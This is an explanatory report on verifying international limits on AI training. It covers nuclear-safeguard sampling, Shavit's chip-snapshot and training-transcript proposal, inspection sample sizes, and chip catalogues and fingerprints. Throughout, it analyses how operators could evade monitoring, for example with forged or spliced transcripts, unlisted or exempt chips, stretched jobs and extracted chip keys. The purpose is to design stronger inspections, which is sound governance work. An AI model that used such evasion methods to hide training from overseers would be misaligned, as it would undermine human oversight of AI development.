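The guarantee weakens with realistic instruments and items that are large compared with the goal. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues calculate the worst case for an enrichment plant with made-up but realistic numbers. If the diverter must take everything from one stratum, the best choice is natural uranium, with a 13.2 percent risk of detection. If the diverter can combine strata, the risk falls to 11.2 percent, and the best plan uses no natural uranium. The goal is 75 kg of uranium-235 if it comes from enriched cylinders, which hold 60 kg each, so emptying one cylinder yields 80 percent of the goal, at a risk of 8.8 percent. Taking the rest from depleted cylinders carries a further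 risk of 2.6 percent and avoids opening a second enriched cylinder.

In an example with four strata of plutonium, the detection probability falls from 90.8 to 84.6 percent. A plan that meets a 90 percent target in every stratum can therefore miss it for the facility as a whole.

Finding the diverter's best plan takes a lot of computation, because the risk jumps whenever the best number of items changes. Bevill and colleagues first tried all 810,000 combinations in the enrichment example, which took 15 seconds. A faster method, which merges two strata at a time and keeps only the least risky way to obtain each amount, gave the same answer in under 0.3 seconds. Both methods cover only a grid of possible amounts, so the diverter may have a slightly better plan that falls between grid points, and the true detection probability may be a little lower than the reported one.

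### How likely does detection have to be?

The agency's task is to deter diversion as well as to detect it. In the theory of inspection games, the inspector and the diverter each choose a strategy while expecting the other to choose well. Suppose a state gains $G$ if it diverts material undetected, and suffers a penalty $L$ and loses the gain if inspectors detect it. With a detection probability of $p$, diversion doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

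$$pL > (1-p)G \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the penalty for cheating is four times the gain, any detection probability above 20 percent is enough to deter it. Even the fuel pond plan, with its 13 percent chance of detection, would deter a state that faced a penalty seven times its gain. On this argument, an inspector with a small budget can still deter cheating if someone else imposes a large enough penalty.

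The argument fails if the gain is very large. A government that believes it needs a bomb to survive may value one at 20 times any penalty it expects. Deterring that government would require a detection probability above 95.2 percent, but the agency aims for 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material.

An uncertain penalty weakens deterrence just as much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties. The agency can suspend its assistance and ask for materials back, which Baker considers weak deterrents, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council, where other states decide what to do. Suppose the penalty would equal the gain, but there is only an even chance that anyone acts on a detection, and otherwise the state keeps what it took. Cheating then has an expected gain of zero if detection is certain and a positive one if it is not, so larger samples can't make the state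 expect a loss.

The result also depends on how the model treats time. Krieger counts about 64 possible inspection models, which differ, for instance, in whether the violator wants to delay discovery as long as possible or only has to stay undetected for a critical period. The agency tries to inspect often enough to find a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. It usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say modern enrichment is too fast for these intervals.

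The simple game also gives the state only two options, to comply or to divert declared material. Several states found a third.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Baker reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and similar treaties, the arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and the bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. No state is publicly known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspections of declared sites.

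This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that inspections would catch a determined diverter, because there were few diversion attempts to detect. The lack of attempts could mean that inspections deterred diversion, or that states that wanted a bomb preferred to work where inspectors never went.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and the safeguards did not reveal them in time. Iraq came closest to a bomb. Part of its secret programme ran in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors were visiting, and other countries learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors would have found nothing wrong even with a perfect sample of the declared material.

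The negotiators designed the safeguards for declared sites. Baker collects several explanations from experts for this choice: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states couldn't build a whole fuel cycle alone, and considered wide-ranging inspections politically impossible. The agency also had no good method for finding hidden facilities.

After Iraq, the agency negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements that let inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and, with some qualifications, visit almost any location in a country. States had to accept them one by one, and many had not by 2023. The agency still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. The protocols have hardly been tested. Baker found only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme with a protocol in force. Inspectors did find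 unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there.

Accounting for declared material can sometimes expose a hidden programme. In North Korea, the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. But this works only if the hidden activity leaves an inconsistency in the declared records, and a chip that was never catalogued may not leave one.

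### Where chips differ from plutonium

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium with a scale or a radiation detector until someone puts it back. An AI chip, however, weighs the same and still works after finishing a forbidden job. Counting and weighing chips can reveal that some are missing, but not what the others computed. Baker also sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the particles that reveal enrichment plants.

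An operator hiding a forbidden job faces a choice like that of a thief at a fuel pond, who can take many pins from a few assemblies or a few pins from many. The operator could run the job on each chip for only a tenth of the time, but would then need ten times as many chips to finish by the same date. Whether this helps the operator depends on how well the inspector can recognise a chip that ran the job only briefly, just as the thief's best strategy depends on how many missing pins an instrument can detect.

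A significant quantity is harder to define for AI computation than for nuclear material. Experts disagree about how much plutonium a bomb needs, but physics sets a minimum. The computation needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold and increasing its sample sizes.

Chips are easier to trace at the source than nuclear material, because a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, while uranium mines and nuclear facilities are spread over many countries. But nuclear inspectors can do their work without learning much about how a state builds its centrifuges or missiles, whereas an inspector who examines a chip's records may need information about the AI model. Baker leaves open whether inspectors can verify AI agreements while protecting secrets as well as nuclear inspections do.

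## Shavit's 2023 proposal: sampling chips to catch large training runs

An inspector needs a record of a chip's work to learn what it has computed. Shavit proposed in 2023 that accelerators make such records while they train a model. The operator would keep enough information to explain each record, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to confirm that the records are genuine. The proposal is a high-level design with several unsolved problems, the biggest of which is how to tell a true explanation from a forged one.

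### Snapshots of the weights

During training, each chip's memory holds a part of the model's weights called a shard. These are millions or billions of numbers that change with every training step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, interrupt the work at random moments and take a snapshot of the shard.

The firmware sends the snapshot to the ordinary processor that hosts the chip, and the operator stores it. The firmware also computes the shard's hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different shard with the same hash. The hash stays in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to. This suits datacenters with no connection to the outside world. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and waits for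 a receipt before resuming work.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it prevents the operator from later presenting different weights. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could load fake weights just before it.

In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would leave more evidence, but each one briefly freezes a chip, and the other chips in the job may have to wait for it. A job on 10,000 chips would involve 1,000 snapshots a day. If each one held up the whole job for a second, the job would run 1.2 percent slower.

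An operator could try to install firmware that takes no snapshots. To prevent this, chips would have to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature, and manufacturers would have to sign only versions that take snapshots. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its processors. Chips would also have to reject older firmware, and prove well before an inspection that they had the new version. Otherwise the operator could put off installing the new version until the day before the inspector arrives.

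The firmware must also locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from one training program to another. An operator could direct the firmware to a region of harmless numbers instead. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the running program with each snapshot, so that inspectors can work out later where the weights were. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has approved.

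### The training transcript

A hash doesn't show how large the job was or what it was for, so the operator has to keep a training transcript for each model. The transcript contains the training settings, the random seed, the data in the order the chips processed it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of the transcript's contents.

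Repeating a training run with the same seed, settings and data gives almost the same weights. There are far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible shards, even if each weight is rounded to 0 or 1. Shavit therefore finds it plausible that an operator would struggle to produce a false transcript that leads to the same shard.

Operators would need a transcript for every training job on a sampled chip, even a small experiment. A shard from a large model can look just like one from a small model, and the inspector needs the transcript to distinguish them. Storage would be a significant expense, since a single checkpoint can take up terabytes and the operator has to keep it until the inspector is done.

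In return, the parties can agree on rules that cover more than the amount of computing. A transcript shows whether the training data included code for attacking computers and how much of the training used reinforcement learning. Inspectors can also run agreed tests on the finished model. For example, a rule could allow large training runs for code-writing models only if the models score below a set limit on a test of hacking skills.

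### What happens at an inspection

The operator first reports the hashes from its chips, along with the hashed transcripts that explain them. The inspector then draws chips at random from a directory of chips and their owners, which would have to exist first. For each chip drawn, the inspector does the following:

1. Check the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip. This confirms that it is the right chip and that the operator hasn't secretly resold it.
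2. Read the hashes in the chip's log and compare them with the operator's report.
3. Look for physical signs that someone has tampered with the logging.

Chips could also send their logs over a network, which Shavit thinks might be enough to deter most operators. But a government with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its protections, so the inspector has to look for the damage that most such attacks leave.

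Inspectors can visit the datacenter, which makes sense if it holds several of the chips drawn. An operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site after removing storage drives and other sensitive parts. In practice this means sending whole servers, so if each holds eight chips, a sample of 44 chips could put 352 out of service. Transport also gives the operator more time alone with the chips after the draw.

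### Rerunning parts of the training

The inspector now has to find out whether the transcripts are true. Repeating every training run in full would cost as much as the original runs, and the inspector would see the operator's data and models. Shavit instead proposes rerunning short segments on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have checked. It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so secrets can't leak from it. A test goes like this:

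1. The inspector gives the cluster the hashes that the operator reported earlier, and the operator supplies the actual settings, data and checkpoints. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
2. The cluster loads one checkpoint, $W_i$, and repeats the next $k$ training steps with the recorded data. This gives the weights $W'_{i+k}$.
3. It compares the result with the operator's checkpoint for the same step, $W_{i+k}$, and accepts the segment if the distance between them, $\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert$, is below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the segment ends at a snapshot, the cluster compares the matching part of the weights with the shard from the chip.
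4. The cluster tells the inspector only whether the transcript passed or failed.

The tolerance is necessary because small random differences in how hardware calculates make even two honest runs diverge. Different types of chip may also give slightly different results, so each type might need its own trusted cluster.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

Suppose the agreed threshold $H$ is $10^{26}$ FLOP. Only a snapshot taken after the model's training has passed $H$ can prove a violation. A snapshot taken at $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP can't, because the operator could have stopped training right after it. A run that stops just past $H$ produces very few incriminating snapshots, so it will almost certainly escape detection.

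Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least $2H$ FLOP. Such a run performs at least another $H$ FLOP after crossing the threshold, and every snapshot taken during that time is incriminating.

Suppose the inspector checks enough chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of $2H$. If a run on the same number of chips stops at $1.5H$, the inspector has half as many rounds to find it. The chance of a miss rises from 0.1 to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32 percent, so the chance of detection is 68 percent. The chance of detection is 21 percent for a run of $1.1H$ and 99 percent for a run of $3H$.

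The parties could get around this by setting the legal limit at half the size that worries them. Shavit also points out that models improve slowly as computing increases, so missing a violation of less than double the limit may not matter much. An inspector who wants to stop a run before it reaches the limit can use a lower threshold and take samples continuously.

### Deriving the sample size

The number of chips to inspect follows from the datacenter formula $(1-qr)^n$, where $q$ is the participating share, $r$ the trace rate and $n$ the number of checks. Shavit's version uses these quantities:

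- $H$, the threshold in FLOP, which is also the size of the second stage
- $a$, the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- $T$, the length of the second stage in days
- $C$, the number of chips in the catalogue
- $f$, the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day
- $T_m$, the monitoring period, or the number of days between rounds of inspection
- $s$, the number of chips the inspector checks in each round
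- $p$, the detection probability the inspector wants

To perform $H$ FLOP in $T$ days, the operator needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips. The participating share is therefore

$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}$$

The snapshots come at random, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a chip takes none in $T_m$ days is $e^{-fT_m}$. By the end of one monitoring period, a participating chip holds at least one incriminating snapshot with probability

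$$r = 1 - e^{-fT_m}$$

With one snapshot every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days, $r$ is 95 percent. In later rounds $r$ is higher because the chip has had more time to take a snapshot, so using 95 percent for every round is cautious.

The inspector makes $s$ checks in each of $T/T_m$ rounds, and each check misses with probability of at most $1-qr$. Therefore

$$P(\text{miss}) \leq (1-qr)^{sT/T_m}$$

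This should be no more than $1-p$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-qr)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives Shavit's Equation 1, with $q$ and $r$ standing for the two expressions above:

$$s \geq \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-qr)}$$

The derivation assumes that the second stage begins at the start of a monitoring period. If it begins midway, the first round is less likely to find a snapshot, and detection may come one period later.

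### From GPT-3 to the whole world

Take a job the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 3,630 H100-days, so ten H100s could do it in a year. For an operator with 1,000 H100s, the participating share is 1 percent. Multiplying by the 95 percent trace rate gives 0.946 percent per check, and 90 percent detection requires

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-0.00946)} \approx 242$$

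checks over the year. This is just under 20 every 30 days. Rounding up to 20 gives 243 a year, the figure in Shavit's table. The table's caption gives a period of 30 days, but a run of 30 days would require only 229 checks a year. The published figures match a run of 365 days with inspections every 30 days.

Here are more of Shavit's results for 90 percent detection. PaLM is a 2022 Google model. The other two are projections of what larger versions of Chinchilla, the model in the paper's title, would need.

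| Job | Size (FLOP) | Checks a year, 1,000 H100s | Checks a year, 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

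When only a small share of the chips participates in a run, the inspector needs about 2.4 checks a year for every run of size $H$ that all the catalogued chips together could complete in a year. A thousand H100s could complete 100 runs the size of GPT-3 in a year, so the inspector needs 243 checks. How long the operator takes over the run hardly affects the number of checks.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world a few years later. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a job of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Detecting such a job would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

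The same calculation can use more recent numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At full use and 16-bit precision, these could complete about 6,300 runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP a year. Detecting one such run with 90 percent probability would take about 15,300 checks, which would require 15 inspectors. Detecting a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 153,000 checks.

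The 20 million are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations. The conversion doesn't change the number of checks if the job runs on chips of average speed, because the formula depends only on the total capacity $aC$. But if the average chip is as fast as an H100 and the operator picks TPUv7s, the job needs fewer than half as many chips, and the inspector has to make about 35,000 checks. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of different mass. The chip inspector can solve it by giving faster chips a proportionally higher chance of selection.

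Training with 8-bit numbers would also roughly double the number of checks, to 30,000. The computing capacity of the world's stock of chips grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Another year of such growth from the end of 2025 would raise the 15,300 checks to about 40,000.

Shavit expected this growth, but argued that the most worrying runs are probably those near the frontier, and that these grow too. Catching a run the size of Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, would take only about 3,100 checks with the chips of late 2025. This argument is less reassuring if the danger comes from a particular capability, because reaching the same capability takes less computing every year.

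The staffing estimates also leave out most of the work on transcripts. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days has three on average after a month, so 15,300 checks turn up at least 46,000 snapshots. Nearly all will come from permitted jobs, but operators must still explain every one. One transcript can cover all the snapshots from a job, but each small experiment needs its own.

### Fewer chips for longer

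Running a job on fewer chips for longer barely lowered the chance of detection in the datacenter with 22 checks a month, and a formula shows how far it can fall. Suppose the original job would use a share $b$ of the chips and the inspector checks $s$ chips per round. If the operator takes $k$ times as long with $1/k$ of the chips, the detection probability is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{b}{k}\right)^{ks}$$

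As $k$ grows, this falls towards $1-e^{-bs}$ but never below it. For a job on 20 percent of the chips, the largest share that Shavit considered, stretching the job can reduce the chance of detection from 90 percent to no less than 87 percent. The loss is bigger for jobs that would fill most of a datacenter. If the job would use half of the chips and the inspector checks four per round, the chance of detection can fall from 94 to 86 percent, but the inspector can easily make a few more checks in this case.

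The result depends on repeated sampling. With only one inspection, an operator who uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long cuts the chance of detection from 90 percent to about 21 percent, because the chance of a miss rises from 0.1 to $0.1^{1/10}$, or about 0.79. An agreement that allows only one inspection, or that lapses before a slow run ends, therefore protects much less than the formula implies.

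### More chips for less time

The operator could try the opposite and use many chips so briefly that most of them never take a snapshot during the training run. This is like the thief at the fuel pond who takes a few pins from each of many assemblies, and who does best by staying just below an instrument's detection threshold. Random snapshots have no such threshold, because even a chip used for only an hour has a small chance of recording the run.

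Suppose the operator needs 30,000 chip-days of computing. If it uses 1,000 chips for 30 days each, about 950 chips end up with an incriminating snapshot. If it uses 10,000 chips for three days each, about 2,590 do, or 26 percent of the chips. The expected number of snapshots is 3,000 either way, but with more chips, fewer snapshots fall on the same chip, so more chips carry evidence.

To prove that this always holds, let each participating chip work for $t$ days. The job needs $H/(at)$ chips, and an inspector who checks one chip after the run finds a snapshot with probability

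$$\frac{H}{aCt}\left(1-e^{-ft}\right) = \frac{H}{aC} \cdot \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t f e^{-fx}\,dx$$

The right-hand side is a constant times the average value of $fe^{-fx}$ between 0 and $t$. Since $fe^{-fx}$ falls as $x$ increases, reducing $t$ raises this average and therefore always raises the chance of detection. It makes no difference whether the chips work at the same time or take turns.

### Chips from several owners

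Suppose that five operators with 100,000 chips each contribute 2,000 chips to a secret job. An inspector who makes 22 checks at only one of them has a 36 percent chance of finding the job. If a single operator had supplied all 10,000 chips, the same 22 checks would have had a 90 percent chance. Making 22 checks at each of the five operators brings the chance back to 89 percent. Operators therefore gain almost nothing by splitting the job if the inspector samples all of them at the same rate. But inspectors must then visit every operator all the time, including those nobody suspects.

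Developers often spread work over chips from several owners, even when they aren't trying to hide it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. To check a developer, an inspector therefore has to sample chips that belong to other companies and get transcripts from both the developer and the chips' owners.

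Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If all five accepted inspections, the sample would cover most of the world's chips. But the remaining 29 percent of capacity could still complete about 1,800 runs a year of $10^{26}$ FLOP each, and sampling the five companies' chips would not detect any of them.

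### Chips that do other work

Climate models and other scientific programs have no weights to record. Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell such work from training, and also wanted to spare universities and small research groups the cost of compliance. Until someone finds one, operators would need a way to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

Even a small exemption can be enough to hide a large job. A 90-day job of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs only about 13 percent of a datacenter with 100,000 H100s, so an operator who exempts that share could run the whole job on uninspected chips.

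To narrow the gap, Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they are of little use for large-scale training, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm how an operator had connected them. Alternatively, all chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory and program, and inspectors could decide afterwards which ones came from training.

The easiest case is inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The weights are in memory then too, so the firmware can record them in the same way. Exempting inference could leave half of a leading developer's capacity uninspected, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development.

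### Forged transcripts

In 2023, the hardest open problem was preventing an operator from explaining a snapshot with a false transcript. The idea of rerunning segments came from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. Later papers showed how to fool this method.

Shavit needed something stronger, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The checks must be fast and almost always accept the true transcript. Turning the true transcript into a substantially different one that is likely to pass must take more than a certain amount of computing. This is harder to achieve than Proof-of-Learning because the cheater ran the original job, so they have the true transcript to work from, and they may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than the job itself took.

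Some forgeries are easy to prevent. An operator could claim that the recorded weights were just the random numbers training began with, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the threshold. Both tricks fail if every run must start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, because the inspector can then reproduce the starting point.

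The scheme could also require the operator to commit to the data and settings before training starts by storing a hash of them in the chip's log. Nobody knows then what the weights will be at the next snapshot, so the operator can't design a false transcript to match them. But this doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, where a model often generates its own data during training.

The problem was still open in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates weight logging as moderately feasible within one to five years and suggests trying it even on existing chips. For the transcripts, it proposes adding tests of what the model remembers at each checkpoint, because a model should show signs of the data it has just trained on.

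Such tests are useful against a forgery that Baker and colleagues describe, in which the operator takes genuine segments from different training runs and presents them as one continuous run. Every segment passes when the inspector reruns it, because only the joins are false. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and one false join, rerunning 29 segments at random has a 3 percent chance of hitting it. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer running low-compute tests on every segment to running compute-heavy tests on a few.

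Rerunning random segments works better against an operator who has made up a substantial part of the transcript. *SciCheck* (2026) tests a forger who skips a tenth of the training and submits the same checkpoint as the start and end of each skipped segment. By the usual formula, rerunning 29 random segments is enough to catch this forger 95 percent of the time. In a trial with only ten segments per run, 22 of 45 forgeries of a convolutional neural network passed, although the exact calculation predicted that about 30 percent would. In 21 of those 22, the sample included none of the skipped segments, so they passed because the sample was small and somewhat unlucky, not because rerunning failed to expose a skipped segment.

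Other researchers have reduced the computing these checks need or made them more tolerant of noise. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns. The method can show whether particular data was part of the training. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it added little work for the trainer. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections made to the weights, and allows for the differences that normal hardware produces, on the premise that digit-for-digit reruns are hard to arrange on the optimised systems developers use.

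A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but these proofs are still far too slow. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token (a fragment of text) for a model with 13 billion weights. Their own method instead reruns small blocks inside a protected part of an ordinary processor.

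These results make segment checks more practical, but they mostly concern an easier situation than Shavit's. In Jin and colleagues' work, the customer chooses the data and settings and wants to know whether a cloud company followed them. The forger in *SciCheck* wants to avoid doing the work. In Shavit's situation, an operator hiding a forbidden run has done all the work, using data and settings it chose in secret, and may do a second run to cover up the first.

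Inspecting more chips doesn't help much against such an operator, because all the snapshots come from the same job and one convincing forged transcript can explain them all. The forgery is still risky, though, because, as Shavit points out, the operator must finalize the transcript before learning how the inspector will test it, and inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

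## The chip-owner directory: what a trustworthy catalogue requires

The calculations so far assume that the inspector has a complete list of chips. If the list is incomplete, the inspector can find only the part of a job that ran on listed chips. A good list therefore matters more than a larger sample, and it takes work at every stage from manufacture to disposal.

### How gaps in the list affect detection

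Suppose an operator runs a job on 10,000 chips. The catalogue lists 100,000 of the operator's chips, and the inspector checks 44 of those. Let $c$ be the fraction of the job's chips that the catalogue lists. With $K$ chips in the job, $N$ chips on the list and $n$ checks,

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1-\frac{cK}{N}\right)^n$$

| Job's chips on the list | Detection with 44 checks | Checks for 99% detection |
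|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 44 |
| 90% | 98% | 49 |
| 50% | 90% | 90 |
| 10% | 36% | 459 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

If a tenth of the job's chips are missing from the list, the inspector needs only five more checks. Random gaps would do almost no harm, because they would remove about the same fraction of the job's chips as of other chips, leaving the job's share of the listed chips about the same. The danger is that an operator who knows which chips are missing will run the job on them.

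A list that includes most of an operator's chips can still miss a large job. Suppose the operator has 100,000 listed H100s and 5,000 unlisted ones, which makes the list 95 percent complete. A 90-day job of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 1,300 H100s at full use, so the operator can run all of it on unlisted chips. With 44 checks, the chance of detection is then zero, compared with 44 percent if the job ran on listed chips. A job of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs 12,900 chips, at least 7,900 of them listed, so using the unlisted chips lowers the chance of detection only from 99.8 to 97 percent. Shavit expects chips outside the system to set a lower limit on the size of job that inspectors can reliably detect.

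### Vanished chips and unlisted chips

An inspector can check whether a chip is still at its listed location by drawing its identifier from the list and asking to see it. If the operator has secretly sold 1,000 of 100,000 listed chips, 299 requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip that the operator can't produce. This method can't detect chips that were never listed, because the inspector draws only from the list.

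Baker therefore proposes a separate inspection of the building to find unlisted chips. Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some of them. They also search rooms that supposedly hold no chips, compare the building with its plans, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips out during the visit.

Suppose a datacenter contains 110,000 chips, but the catalogue lists only 100,000. An inspector who samples from the list will never find the other 10,000. If the inspector instead picks positions in the racks at random, each has a 9 percent chance of holding an unlisted chip, and 49 checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. A count would also reveal the surplus, unless the operator had moved 10,000 listed chips elsewhere to make the total match. Reading the identifiers of the chips in the racks would still expose the swap.

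*Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors. NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of these chips reached China. An inspector with the identifiers of all 136,000, rather than just a count, could have investigated quickly. If 50,000 were missing, ten random requests would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

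Electricity use gives a rougher check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a datacenter with 100,000 listed chips should draw at most about 100 megawatts, and a reading of 110 would need an explanation. However, an operator could leave a tenth of the listed chips idle and use their power to run unlisted ones.

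Inspectors can also compare the list with what the factories made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory the leading chip designers use. If each accelerator needs six stacks of memory, a plant that received 6.6 million stacks and registered a million chips would have 600,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 100,000 more chips.

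Some of that memory will have gone into chips that failed testing. If inspectors know the failure rate only to within five percentage points, about 50,000 chips could go undetected. That is enough to run almost four 90-day jobs of $10^{26}$ FLOP each at the same time. Inspectors can therefore use production totals to detect a large secret stockpile, but to find a smaller one, they would also have to account for the rejected chips.

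### One identifier for each chip

The parties must first agree on what each entry in the list represents. A server, a board inside it and the processor on that board can each have a number. If the list records only servers, an operator can remove the processors and still show the inspector every listed server.

No two chips may share an identifier. Otherwise, an operator could copy the identifiers of 10,000 listed chips onto 10,000 secret ones and always show the inspector the listed chips. Removing an identifier helps an operator less, provided that the rules treat any unmarked chip as a violation.

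A serial number burned into the silicon is harder to change than a printed label, but if the inspector reads it through the operator's software, the software can report a false number.

The cryptographic key inside each advanced chip is much harder to copy. The check works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and enters the matching public key in the catalogue.
2. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
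3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The inspector uses the public key to confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have made that signature.

Because the number is new each time, the operator can't replay an old answer. But anyone who extracts the secret key can build a decoy that answers correctly. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. They point out that NVIDIA did not design the security system that holds these keys to withstand advanced physical attacks.

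### Keys that nobody can replace

An attacker with an ion beam has to extract keys one chip at a time, but a flaw in the cryptography could expose all of them at once. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

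The two companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the keys in AI chips are at risk. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key algorithms (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

A serious weakness in the signature algorithm might let an attacker calculate a chip's secret key from its public key, and the catalogue would contain every chip's public key. An operator could then sell listed chips and have an ordinary computer answer remote checks in their place. During a visit, the operator could pass off an uninvolved chip as the one the inspector had drawn. If the manufacturer signed firmware with the same algorithm, the operator might also be able to install firmware that takes no snapshots of the weights.

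Chips are harder to update than websites, which can switch to new keys and algorithms within months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the National Security Agency warned on December 2 that owners may find it difficult or impossible to update hardware roots of trust, the components that hold a device's basic keys and check its firmware. The agency told owners of sensitive systems to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

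Replacing millions of accelerators to repair a catalogue would be very expensive. Manufacturers could instead give each new chip two keys based on different mathematics, so that one still works if the other fails. They could also make the keys replaceable, but an operator might move a chip's identity to another chip during the change, so an inspector or someone else both sides trust would have to be present.

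### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

Another way to recognise a chip is to measure small differences that arise in manufacturing. Tee and Happel did this with 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through a cloud provider. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the number it receives. The order of arrival differs slightly from chip to chip.

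The inspector supplies a starting number, called a seed, which determines how long each unit waits and which of its threads joins the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip, so an operator can't record one answer and reuse it. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would have to run the program with many seeds and store the results. A later inspection would use a seed the operator had not seen.

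In the test, each H200 ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, and each run took 2.9 seconds. Tee and Happel registered eight of the ten runs and compared the other two with the register. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better match of two runs identified it every time.

A test on 24 chips can't establish the error rate for a catalogue of millions. Even the perfect result has a 95 percent confidence interval that extends down to 98.5 percent. If 1.5 percent of honest chips failed the check, inspecting 44 honest chips would raise at least one false alarm about half the time. A larger catalogue is also more likely to contain two chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel still want to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

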